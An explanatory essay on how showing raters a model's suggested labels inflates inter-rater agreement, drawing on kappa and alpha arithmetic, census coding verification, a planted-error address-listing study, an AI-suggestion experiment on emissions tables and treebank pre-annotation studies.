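# What inter-rater agreement measures once raters see model-suggested labels first

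## Why agreement counts as evidence, and what a shared suggestion does to it

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who label the same items give them the same labels. Researchers report it as a plain percentage or as the amount beyond what chance would produce. It matters wherever data come from human judgement, such as whether a newspaper article favours a candidate, which occupation a survey answer describes, or whether a chatbot's reply is correct. Most such items have no answer key, so a project has several people label at least a sample of them and counts the matches.

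Many of those raters now start from a suggestion, which is a label that a language model or other program produces and the rater sees before judging. The rater then accepts or changes it. An unassisted rating is one that a rater makes without seeing a suggestion or anyone else's answer. It is much less clear what two matching ratings are evidence of when both raters saw the same suggestion than when both ratings were unassisted.

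The oldest reason to collect several labels per item is to find out whether the data depend on who did the labelling. Hayes and Krippendorff argue in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007) that if raters agree well, another set of raters could replace them and produce about the same data. Artstein and Poesio add in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that raters who produce consistently similar labels have probably understood the guidelines in a similar way and will go on applying them that way.

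Researchers also merge the labels, typically by majority vote. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, for example, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) keep a label if at least three of five annotators chose it. The merged labels often become a gold standard, the set that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. Language technology researchers also use the agreement figure to judge how difficult a task is and to estimate the best score a machine could reach, as Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. An inflated figure can therefore make a hard task look easy and make the estimate too high.

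### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. The definition that Artstein and Poesio quote from a 1955 paper by William Scott specifies that the two analysts code the same data "independently", and the rest of the argument depends on that condition.

The plain percentage includes matches that would happen by chance. Suppose 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the utterances, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

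Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write Ao for observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Kappa's denominator is the most agreement the raters could reach beyond chance, and its numerator is how much they did reach. Artstein and Poesio work through a case with 100 utterances. Two coders both chose "statement" for 20 of them, both chose "request" for 50 and split on the other 30, so Ao is 0.70. One coder used "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which makes Ae 0.54. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, so coders who agreed on 70 per cent of the utterances reached roughly a third of the agreement attainable beyond chance.

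No principled line separates a good kappa from a bad one. In *Beyond kappa*, Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) give the usual rule of thumb, under which values below about 0.40 are poor, values above about 0.75 are excellent and the rest are fair to good. They also note that the best-known set of cut-offs was "clearly arbitrary", as its proposers admitted.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

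α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement the raters showed, and De is the disagreement to expect if labels had no connection with items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each mark ten items 0 or 1 and differ on four of them, so Do is 0.40. Their twenty marks contain fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two marks drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), so De is about 0.44. Alpha is 1 − Do/De, or about 0.095, which means their agreement is only slightly better than chance even though they agree on 60% of the items.

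Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. It can also give less weight to small disagreements than to large ones. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five observers rated on a four-step scale whether newspaper coverage made a political challenger look like a loser or a winner. Alpha was 0.76 with the steps treated as ordered and 0.48 with them treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were only one step wide.

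Methodologists disagree about which coefficient to use. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa takes each rater's own habits as its baseline, so two raters who differ systematically in how often they use a category can end up with a higher value. This disagreement matters little for the problem of suggestions, because both coefficients remove only the agreement that raters would reach if their labels had nothing to do with the items. They still count agreement that raters reach because some other influence steered them to the same label on the same item.

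### What the raters are supposed to share

Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, written for users of a program for coding documents, distinguishes stability (one person repeats the work and gets the same result), replicability (different people working independently get the same result) and accuracy (the result matches a trusted standard). Accuracy is the strongest of these, but trusted standards are rarely available, and where one exists there is little reason to do more coding. In practice, then, researchers usually rely on replicability. Researchers in this field know that replicable results can still be wrong. As Artstein and Poesio put it, two observers of an event can "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

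Agreement is still decent evidence about the labels because the raters have so little in common. Raters work independently when they do not confer or see each other's answers. This does not make their labels statistically independent, which would mean that knowing one rater's label did not help predict the other's. Competent raters who work independently produce strongly related labels because they are looking at the same item, and researchers hope to find this relation. If two raters share only the item and the written instructions, only those can explain why they match more often than expected by chance.

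Krippendorff therefore wants coders "informed by identical written coding instructions, and only these". Departures from this condition inflate agreement and give false assurance. He lists familiar examples from ordinary projects: recruiting coders who know each other well, training them thoroughly without documenting it, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, and settling uncertain cases by consensus. None of these involves a machine, but a model's suggestion breaches the same condition more directly, because it gives raters a common answer for every item rather than the common tendency that undocumented training produces.

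If the model is counted as part of the instrument, along with the guidelines, high agreement does show that the whole procedure is repeatable. Other raters given the same suggestions will probably produce similar data. But raters would also agree perfectly if they all copied the model, so high agreement no longer supports the conclusion people usually want, which is that the categories are clear enough for different readers to find them in the material.

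### Anchoring and over-reliance

Psychologists call the pull of a suggestion anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described how people start from an initial value and adjust it too little, so their answers stay near it. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune that gave a number between 0 and 100, then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen a 10 and 45 among those who had seen a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

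The finding has held up. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which is large and remains so after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was weaker or absent in some conditions, including when people knew the anchor was random and when studies offered incentives or training against the bias, so the early result on payment is not conclusive.

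All of that evidence concerns numbers, but a rater cannot move part of the way from "statement" to "request". A model's suggestion is also usually far better than a number from a spun wheel. Berzak and colleagues describe anchoring more loosely, as the effect of existing values on people's decisions, mostly by drawing answers towards those values, and this description fits labelling better. Shared anchoring occurs when several raters are anchored on the same suggestion and their labels agree for that reason.

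Over-reliance means following a wrong suggestion where the rater, working alone, would have been right. A rater who accepts a correct label does no harm, even if they accept it because they are tired. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses "undercorrection" for errors that a reviewer leaves in place and "overcorrection" for correct suggestions that a reviewer changes to wrong ones.

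Beck and colleagues draw on older research on the coding of survey answers to explain why people leave errors uncorrected. To save mental effort, people apply shortcuts instead of weighing each case, let trust in a source override reasoning, and expect a system's output to follow some logic even where it is wrong. Beck and colleagues also note that some studies reporting high quality for machine-suggested labels measured quality by inter-rater agreement, which may overestimate it when all the raters saw the same suggestions.

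### A model of uptake

How far agreement can mislead depends on how often raters take suggestions and on how good the suggestions are. A small model makes the dependence explicit. Two raters see the same suggestion. Each, separately, adopts it with probability u, the uptake rate, and otherwise judges as if it were not there. Let a be the rate at which two unassisted raters agree with each other, and m the rate at which an unassisted rating matches the suggestion. Every item then falls under one of these headings:

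- Both raters adopt the suggestion. This happens with probability u × u = u², and they agree for certain.
- One adopts it and the other judges alone. Either rater can be the one who adopts, so the probability is 2u(1−u). They agree if the lone judgement happens to match the suggestion, which it does at rate m.
- Both judge alone, with probability (1−u)². They agree at rate a, as they would have without any suggestion.

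Adding the pieces gives the assisted agreement A:

A = u² + 2u(1−u)m + (1−u)²a

With u = 0 the formula returns a. With u = 1 it returns 1, whatever the quality of the suggestions.

In a numerical example with two equally common categories, each rater working alone is right 80% of the time and the suggestion is right 70% of the time. Errors are equally likely in both directions, and they are independent between raters and between each rater and the suggestion. Two unassisted raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By the same reasoning, m = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Chance agreement is 0.5, so the unassisted kappa is 0.36.

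If each rater adopts the suggestion 60% of the time, both adopt it on 36% of items, where they always agree. Only one adopts it on 48% of items, where they agree 62% of the time, and neither adopts it on the remaining 16%, where they agree 68% of the time. Overall agreement is therefore 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.62 + 0.16 × 0.68 = 0.77. Kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.53, which moves it from "poor" to "fair to good" in the rule of thumb that Banerjee and colleagues give. Meanwhile, the accuracy of a single label falls from 80% to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 80% = 74%. This six-point loss comes from over-reliance. Out of every 100 items, a rater adopts a wrong suggestion on 14.4 that they would have labeled correctly alone, and a correct suggestion on only 8.4 that they would have labeled incorrectly.

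The table compares this case with others. Its last column gives the chance that a label is correct when two raters agree on it.

| Suggestion | u | Agreement | Kappa | Single label correct | Agreed label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 80% | 94% |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 78% | 92% |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 74% | 81% |
| Coin flip | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 62% | 67% |
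| Right 90% of the time | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 86% | 94% |

The coin flip shows most plainly that correcting for chance does not help. The suggestion carries no information, yet following it raises kappa from 0.36 to 0.42 while accuracy drops by 18 points. Kappa's correction uses only how often each rater picks each category overall, so it cannot account for both raters seeing the same coin-flip result for each item.

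Uptake does not always raise agreement. At u = 0.2 the figure dips from 0.68 to 0.67. Pairs in which only one rater adopts the suggestion are then eight times as common as pairs in which both do (0.32 against 0.04), and in the mixed pairs the adopter brings in errors that the other rater mostly does not share. Subtracting a from A shows when this happens:

A − a = u²(1 + a − 2m) − 2u(a − m)

If raters match the suggestion at least as often as they match each other, any uptake raises agreement. If they match it less often, agreement stays below its original level until u passes 2(a − m) / (1 + a − 2m), which is about 0.27 in the example. Schroeder and colleagues write that showing several annotators the same suggestions "inherently" increases inter-rater reliability. This is right for heavy uptake but too strong as a general rule, because a few careless acceptances of a poor suggestion can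 lower agreement.

### When the suggestion is better than the raters

The bottom row of the table shows why assisted labelling is attractive. Suggestions that are right 90% of the time raise the accuracy of individual labels from 80% to 86%, and agreement rises to 0.82. For this dataset, a researcher would be right to read the higher agreement as a sign of better data.

Agreement adds less evidence that a label is correct when both raters have seen the same suggestion. A label on which two assisted raters agree is correct 94% of the time, no more often than one on which two unassisted raters agree, although assisted pairs agree on far more items. A matching answer from a second rater raises confidence in an unassisted label by 14 points but in an assisted label by only 8, because part of what the second rater seems to confirm came from the suggestion they both saw.

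The effect is clearer in larger panels. If five unassisted raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is correct on 94% of items, because their separate errors tend to cancel. If all five see the suggestion that is right 90% of the time, at the same uptake of 0.6, the majority is correct on only 91%. The vote gets worse even though each rater is more accurate, because errors from a common source do not cancel, however many raters there are. With the suggestion that is right 70% of the time, the majority is correct on 75% of items, barely better than one assisted rater.

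Tversky and Kahneman described the general problem in the same 1974 article. People are more confident in predictions when the inputs are consistent, and inputs are most consistent when they are redundant. But several independent inputs can support a more accurate prediction than several redundant ones of the same quality. Inter-rater agreement measures how consistent the raters' labels are, and a shared suggestion makes those labels redundant.

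A researcher who wants to defend agreement among raters who saw the model's labels first therefore needs a separate argument that those labels are good. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the researcher would have to be confident that the model's interpretation of each category is more correct than the human one, which is hard to verify for subjective categories.

### What the agreement figure leaves open

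The causes of A can't be worked out from its value alone, because the formula has one known quantity and three unknown ones. An agreement of 0.77 arises when raters who are right 80% of the time adopt, at u = 0.6, a suggestion that is right 70% of the time, and 74% of single labels are then correct. The same raters also reach 0.77 when the suggestion is right 90% of the time and u = 0.42, but then 84% of single labels are correct. Raters who are each right about 86% of the time reach the same agreement while ignoring suggestions altogether. A paper that reports only the agreement, or only the corresponding kappa of 0.53, gives readers no way to distinguish these three cases.

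Knowing how often the final labels match the suggestion is not enough to work out how often raters deferred to it. That rate is u + (1−u)m, which adds an equation but still leaves one more unknown than there are equations. A high match rate can mean that raters deferred (high u) or that the model and the raters tend to label items the same way independently (high m). The missing information has to come from ratings that people make without seeing the suggestion, or from some other change to the study design.

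The model's main simplification is that uptake does not depend on the item. Real raters presumably rely on a suggestion more when they are unsure. Suppose a rater working alone is right 95% of the time on an easy half of the items and 65% of the time on a hard half. Average accuracy is still 80%, but unassisted agreement is now 0.91 on the easy items and 0.55 on the hard ones, or 0.73 overall. That is higher than the earlier 0.68 because raters tend to get the same items wrong. Banerjee and colleagues describe this problem in medicine. When a diagnosis divides a continuous condition into two categories, every doctor is likely to misclassify the borderline patients, so the doctors' errors cannot be independent even if the doctors never speak.

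Suppose the suggestion is still right 70% of the time on both easy and hard items, but raters adopt it for 30% of easy items and 90% of hard ones. Average uptake is 0.6, as before. Agreement reaches 0.87, compared with 0.77 if uptake were the same for easy and hard items. Accuracy is 78.5%, compared with 74% under uniform uptake, because raters now defer mostly on hard items, where the suggestion is slightly more accurate than they are. Selective deference is sensible under those conditions, but not if the model is also less accurate on the items people find hard. If the suggestion is right on 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, which again averages 70%, accuracy drops to 72.5% while agreement rises to 0.90.

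The difference between easy and hard items is more troubling than the averages. In the version where the suggestion is right 70% of the time throughout, assisted agreement is 0.82 on the easy items and 0.92 on the hard ones. Without suggestions, raters disagreed on the hard items almost as often as they would have by guessing, which made those items easy to identify. The suggestions make them look like the most reliable part of the dataset. Selective uptake therefore removes disagreement first from the items where it was most informative. Projects routinely use disagreement to find ambiguous items and vague instructions, and Schroeder and colleagues note that researchers in some traditions value it as a record of how differently people read the same text.

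## Checking a code you can already see: official statistics and a test with planted errors

Statistical agencies studied the effect of a visible label decades before language models existed. A census form might contain the words "drives a van for a bakery", which a clerk has to replace with a number from a list of occupations before the answer can be counted. Agencies call this coding. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) puts the coding work for the 1970 Swedish census at more than 300 person-years. Error rates between 10 and 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry, and a coder who received the same answers twice, some time apart, could code more than 10% of them differently. Agencies therefore had other clerks check the codes, and found that it mattered a good deal whether the checker could see the first clerk's code.

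### Dependent and independent verification

In dependent verification the checker works on a visible code:

1. A production coder reads the answer and writes down a code.
2. A checker reads the answer together with that code.
3. If the checker thinks the code is right, it stays. Otherwise the checker replaces it.

In independent verification the checker codes the answer afresh:

1. A production coder codes the answer.
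2. At least one other coder codes it without seeing what anybody else chose.
3. A clerk or a computer compares the codes and applies a rule, usually that the majority code stands.

Independent verification takes more organising, because someone has to hide the first code. Agencies tried masking the codes on the form, copying the forms, and having coders write on separate sheets. Lyberg thought separate sheets worked best. With three coders, the majority decides the code unless all three differ. In their 1970 censuses, the US and Swedish agencies saved money by starting with two coders and calling in a third only where the two differed.

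A rater who corrects a model's suggestions is doing dependent verification, with the model in place of the production coder. If five raters correct the same suggestions, all five are checking the model's code for each item, and none of them has coded it from scratch, even if they never see each other's answers.

### How many errors a dependent checker lets through

*An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris, 1984) describes the checks at the US National Center for Health Statistics, where clerks coded causes of death and other medical information. Studies there and at the Census Bureau had shown that dependent checkers, who see the production coder's codes, tend to accept them. In some cases they agreed with as many as 70% of the wrong codes they saw, but they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that checkers miss 50% of errors.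 *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) also reports that checkers of codes miss at least half.

Because these mistakes are nearly all in one direction, a dependent check makes coding look better than it is. Harris calculates the effect on a sampling plan in which a checker examines 90 codes from a batch and the agency accepts the batch if the checker finds no more than seven errors. A batch with 14% of its codes wrong has about a 5% chance of passing if the checker spots every error, and a 71% chance if the checker misses half of them. The two checkers give almost the same result for batches with error rates up to 4%, so a weak checker, who does the most harm when coding is bad, is hardest to notice when coding is good.

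Statistics Sweden had more or less taken dependent checking for granted until it learned of results from the US Census Bureau. In 1967 it tested the checks made during its 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that had already been processed. The code chosen by the majority was treated as correct, and an expert decided the cases in which all three differed. Lyberg gives detailed counts for one part of the sample. On a person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy variable, checking cut the production coders' errors from 19 to 9 in 1,147 answers, a reduction of about half. On industry, a harder variable that needed a three-digit code, it cut them from 80 to 53 in 548 answers, a reduction of about a third.

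The skilled coders were unanimous on only 86% of the industry answers. Lyberg doubts that a code should count as an error when one of the three also chose it, and warns that the test probably exaggerates how badly dependent checking worked. The difference between the variables still fits what Harris reports from the United States, where dependent checks did better on entries such as sex, age and place of birth than on medical diagnoses. It also supports the earlier uptake model's assumption that people rely more on a visible label when the item is hard. But part of the gap would arise anyway, because a checker working alone also makes more mistakes on industry than on family relationships.

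Lyberg concluded that an agency should put its better coders on production and its weaker ones on checking, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Suppose half of the coders make errors on 10% of answers and the other half on 20%, and dependent checkers from either group catch half of all errors. Then 10% of the final codes are wrong if the weaker coders do production, but only 5% if the better coders do. Planners proposed putting the better coders on production for both the 1965 and the 1970 census, but managers were reluctant. If the same holds when people check a model's labels, a better model will improve the data more than better reviewers will.

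Statistics Sweden first used a computer for coding in regular production in a 1978 survey of household spending. The program looked up each purchase in a dictionary and coded the 65% that it could match, with errors in under 1% of those. Statistics Sweden did not ask people to review these codes, and the program passed the remaining purchases to human coders without a suggestion.

### What agreement between independent coders is worth

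Until 1982, the National Center for Health Statistics had one coder process a whole batch of records and two others independently code the same sample from it. In a study of death records, Harris and a colleague found that all three coders chose the same code in 90.3% of cases. Harris's figures imply that they split two to one in about another 8%. Unanimous codes were right 98.5% of the time, and two-to-one majority codes were right slightly less than 80% of the time.

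A majority code was therefore about 13 times as likely to be wrong when the coders had split as when they had all agreed. The 8% or so of records with split votes contained more than half of all the wrong majority codes, so a supervisor with time to re-examine only a few records could check those first. The agency relied on this in 1982, when it stopped using a third coder except to settle differences. Together with smaller samples, the change cut the staff time for these checks by 75%.

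The same figures imply that a coder working alone was right about 94% of the time. The table gives a rough comparison of what happens when a second person checks that coder's work under each of the two kinds of check. In the table, dependent checkers never change a correct code.

| Second person | The two agree on | Wrong codes among those they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coder | 93% | 2% |
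| Dependent checker who misses half of the errors | 97% | 3% |
| Dependent checker who misses 70% of the errors | 98% | 4% |

Agreement rises as the checking gets worse, so a manager who ranked the three pairs by agreement would put them in the wrong order.

Independent agreement also has limits, because a majority vote assumes that each answer has one right code and that the coders are about equally good. Lyberg repeats an example from death records in which coders should assign 111 if diagnosis X appears, but a later instruction changes this to 123 if diagnosis Y appears too. If two coders stop at the first instruction and a third reads on, the two outvote the third, whose correct code is counted as an error. The US health department tested whether poor coders caused good ones to be charged with errors in this way, and its staff rejected the idea. Lyberg thinks it must happen now and then,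 especially when new instructions arrive in the middle of a census. In tests from the 1970s, an expert reviewed occupation codes on which coders had agreed and judged between 0.7 and 1.8% of them wrong.

Some errors point to a fault in the categories. In an evaluation of the Swedish Labour Force Survey, only about 24% of the errors in industry codes were entirely the coder's fault. Most came from the code list or the aids coders used to apply it. For the 1975 census, the agency merged some occupations that people's written answers were too vague to separate, such as chemists and physicists. Independent coders tend to disagree about such answers, but a dependent checker who accepts the first code records no disagreement that would reveal the problem.

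### Doctored address lists

The agency figures don't show how often the checkers would have made the same mistakes without seeing a code. Eckman (2010), in *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, answered that question for a related job. Before a household survey, workers called listers record every home in small areas. Some start with a blank sheet, while others update an existing address list, which amounts to dependent verification.

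In 49 areas across the United States, Eckman took a list made by earlier listers, removed 556 homes and added 421 false ones. Listers with years of interviewing experience then updated this list, while others listed the same areas from scratch. In the 46 areas where Eckman could match all the records, those who updated the list kept 25.1% of the false homes. Those who worked from scratch recorded 6.6% of them, either because a few of the false homes really existed or because of mistakes in matching addresses. The list therefore accounts for about 18.5 percentage points of the 25.1%.

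The removed homes had a larger effect. Listers who updated the list recorded 96% of the homes still on it, but only 65% of those Eckman had taken off. Among listers who worked from scratch, the two figures were 87% and 82%. Taking a home off the list lowered its chance of being recorded by 26.5 percentage points, after adjusting for the removed homes being slightly harder to find. The list helped where it was right, since listers who had it found more of the untouched homes.

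Some listers told Eckman that when a building was locked, all they could do was trust the list. Listers left a larger share of the planted errors in place in areas where there were more of them, although the difference was statistically clear only for homes removed from the list. Eckman had expected listers to trust the list less in those areas.

Eckman also had data on agreement between people who started from the same list. The Census Bureau had sent two listers separately to each of 215 census blocks. Where it had addresses on file, both listers started from them. The two listers agreed on 80.5% of the homes on file and 64.9% of those that listers added themselves. Among single-family homes, the gap was 22 points after adjusting for features of the home and the area. Shared anchoring would produce such a gap, but there are other possible explanations. Homes already on file may be easier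 to find. Eckman could also match them by identification number but had to match added homes by address, so a misspelled street name could make an agreement look like a disagreement.

### Suggestions attributed to an AI

Beck and colleagues carried this line of research over to AI. Stephanie Eckman was one of the four researchers, and their hypotheses came from the account of dependent verification by Lyberg and colleagues. They recruited 2,784 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific and showed them tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Participants marked the value as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys and Scope 3 the other emissions along its supply chain.)

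Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions by hand, without AI, and planted errors of the kinds that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the correct values. Every participant saw the same ten tables, and the same three always came first. The researchers scored only the other seven, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones.

The experiment varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

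- Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect, and others only had to mark it.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

Having to type in a value made people correct fewer suggestions, so they let more wrong ones stand but also rejected fewer right ones. In Beck and colleagues' plain comparison of groups, accuracy was higher when corrections were required (68% against 66%), a statistically significant difference. In their regressions, which adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent, accuracy did not change. They report the missed errors but not accuracy in the abstract of the version that the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in April 2026.

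Both results depend on the mix of right and wrong suggestions. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, far more than most projects would tolerate from a model. Where suggestions are mostly right, a drop in needless corrections affects accuracy more, so the typing requirement might well raise accuracy, though it would still leave more of the model's errors in the data.

Seeing three wrong suggestions in a row at the start made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. This is consistent with the listers who kept trusting a poor address list, though Beck and colleagues also consider that participants may have judged every table on its merits. The bonus had no meaningful effect either, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win, or because people were already doing their best.

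Attitudes towards AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had filled in a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who viewed AI favourably, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitude was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics, and the pattern held after adjusting for the other variables. This is a correlation, because attitudes can't be randomly assigned, but it suggests that agreement depends partly on whom a project recruits. Two enthusiasts are more likely to accept the same wrong suggestion than an enthusiast and a sceptic are. The participants who had not taken the questionnaire performed much like the enthusiasts, and Beck and colleagues regard them as typical of the American annotators a project would ordinarily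 recruit.

### Errors that require knowing the rules

Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors in the digits, such as a swapped pair, and about 77% of those in which the suggestion gave a value for the wrong year or scope. Carefully comparing the suggestion with the table is enough to find both types. Participants caught only 31% of errors in which the suggested value was in the table but broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the tutorial had explained these rules and every screen showed them at the bottom.

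The 31% doesn't measure how strongly people defer to AI, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, as they acknowledge. They measured how many errors people missed. Some of those people would have chosen the same wrong value from the table on their own, so not every missed error reflects over-reliance.

Results from another table in the experiment suggest that lack of knowledge played a large part. The suggestion there was correct, but recognising this required understanding two different methods of calculating Scope 2 emissions. Only 21% of participants accepted it, though simple deference would have led the rest to accept it too. The trained clerks Harris describes, by contrast, almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. The 31% appears to rest largely on a single table, since only two of the ten had very low accuracy and one of those was the table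 with the correct suggestion. It is therefore a weak basis for a general rate, though the drop on items that need judgement matches what the Swedish and American agencies found.

### What two such annotators would agree on

Beck and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement, but we can use their figures to estimate agreement. Suppose two annotators each miss a rule error 69% of the time, independently. Both miss it on 47.6% of such items (0.69 × 0.69), and both catch it on 9.6% (0.31 × 0.31). They therefore agree on 57.2% of these items, and in 83% of those agreements both have approved a wrong value.

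The next table does the same for the other kinds of error. Its last column shows how often at least three members of a panel of five would approve the wrong value.

| Planted error | Caught by one annotator | Two annotators agree | Agreements that approve a wrong value | Majority of five approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 70% | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong year or scope | 77% | 65% | 8% | 8% |
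| Breaks the rules | 31% | 57% | 83% | 82% |

Agreement is only 13 points lower on rule errors than on digit errors, but when two annotators agree on a digit error, both have nearly always caught it, and when they agree on a rule error, both have usually missed it. Adding annotators and taking the majority therefore helps with digit errors but makes rule errors more likely to be approved. A single annotator approves the wrong value on 69% of rule errors, and a majority of five does so on 82%.

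These percentages apply only to items with a wrong suggestion. In a more realistic dataset, 90% of the suggestions might be right and the other 10% might contain rule errors. If annotators accept all the right ones and enter the correct value whenever they catch an error, two annotators agree on 96% of items, and 5% of the values they agree on are wrong. The second annotator has helped, since 10% of the original suggestions were wrong. But the two annotators disagree on only 4% of items, so their disagreements give no reason to recheck the rest.

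Kappa for this dataset depends on what the researcher counts as a label. If the labels are the annotators' verdicts, "correct" or "incorrect", kappa is 0.29, because both annotators accept nearly everything and would agree on 94% of items by chance. If the labels are the final emissions values, which differ from table to table, the annotators would hardly ever agree by chance, and kappa is about 0.96.

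## Grammar annotation: correcting the output of a parser

Since the early 1990s, linguists have several times compared grammar labels that people made with and without suggestions. Part-of-speech tagging gives each word a class, such as noun or past-tense verb. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation. In "you need help", "help" is a noun, its head is "need" and the relation is object. Programs that do these tasks are called taggers and parsers, and a collection of sentences analysed this way is a treebank. Developers train and score taggers and parsers on treebanks, but people usually make the treebanks by correcting the output of an earlier tagger or parser.

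### The Penn Treebank experiment

The practice of correcting automatic output goes back to the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) reports an experiment from the start of the project in which four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand, then corrected a tagger's output for four others. Correcting took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, while tagging by hand took 44. Annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when they tagged by hand and on 4.1% when they corrected.

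Berzak and colleagues quote 92.8% agreement from scratch and 96.5% after correction for this experiment. The higher figure leaves out a text full of placeholder symbols for chemical and other formulas, which the guidelines did not cover and the annotators had treated differently from one another. The 92.8% has no such exclusion, so the fairer comparison is with 95.9%, which includes that text. The disagreement over the symbols also exposed a gap in the guidelines, even though the annotators were correcting a tagger's output.

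Marcus and colleagues wrote that consistency "tells us nothing about the validity" of the corrections, so they also compared every version with a benchmark. Hand-tagged texts differed from the benchmark on 5.4% of words, corrected texts on 4.0%, and the tagger's raw output on 9.6%. Correcting the tagger's output therefore looked faster, more consistent and more accurate than tagging by hand, and treebank projects for German, French, Arabic and other languages adopted it.

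The Penn annotators also corrected a parser's output when they marked sentence structure, but Skjærholt (2013) points out in *Influence of preprocessing on dependency syntax annotation* that the project published no comparison with annotation from scratch for that task. The parser, Fidditch, left a phrase unattached whenever it could not determine the phrase's role with certainty, so annotators had to settle many of the hard cases themselves.

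### A good tagger and a poor one

In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) varied the quality of the suggestions. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences from the Penn Treebank by hand, and later corrected automatically generated tags for the same sentences. A tagger that was right on 96.4% of words had tagged half of the sentences, and one that was right on 81.6% had tagged the other half.

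| Tagger | Stronger annotator, by hand → correcting | Weaker annotator, by hand → correcting | Agreement when correcting (pi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 98.4% → 98.2% | 94.1% → 97.1% | 0.983 |
| Poor | 98.1% → 95.8% | 94.6% → 95.2% | 0.944 |

Pi, which is closely related to kappa, was 0.947 for the hand-tagged sentences. With the good tagger, agreement rose largely because the weaker annotator improved. With the poor tagger, agreement hardly changed even though the stronger annotator's accuracy fell by more than two points, so agreement alone would not have revealed the loss. Fort and Sagot thought some of the stronger annotator's new errors were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they concentrated more when working without suggestions.

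The annotators also made different kinds of errors, with more random slips when tagging by hand and more of the tagger's typical mistakes when correcting the good tagger's output. In the corrected versions, each annotator labelled four past participles as adjectives, a confusion typical of the tagger. The stronger annotator had not made that mistake when tagging by hand. Four words in about 500 is few, but two people are far more likely to share mistakes copied from the tagger than random slips.

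The accuracy figures probably favour the suggestions a little. Fort and Sagot scored everything against the Penn Treebank's own tags, which people had produced by correcting a tagger's output, and they had trained their taggers on other parts of the same treebank. A mistake repeated throughout the treebank would therefore have counted as correct.

### Three gold standards for the same sentences

Berzak and colleagues set out to measure how far corrected labels lean towards the program that supplied them. Their annotators were five students at MIT with two months of training and five months of work on a treebank of learner English behind them. The test material was 360 sentences from essays by upper-intermediate learners. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned the five students to different jobs:

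- One annotated the sentence from scratch.
- One reviewed that annotation, which produced the human-based gold standard.
- One reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo, which produced the Turbo-based standard.
- One reviewed the output of a parser called RBG, which produced the RBG-based standard.
- One judged the results wherever the three standards differed.

Reviewers were not told whether a person or a program had made the labels. To guard against passive acceptance, each line of the form also had a marker that the reviewer had to delete to approve the labels.

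The next table gives each parser's labelled attachment score, the percentage of words with both the right head and the right relation. The parsers are a decade old, so the scores matter only for the comparison.

| Gold standard | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo-based | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG-based | 84.42 | 87.87 |

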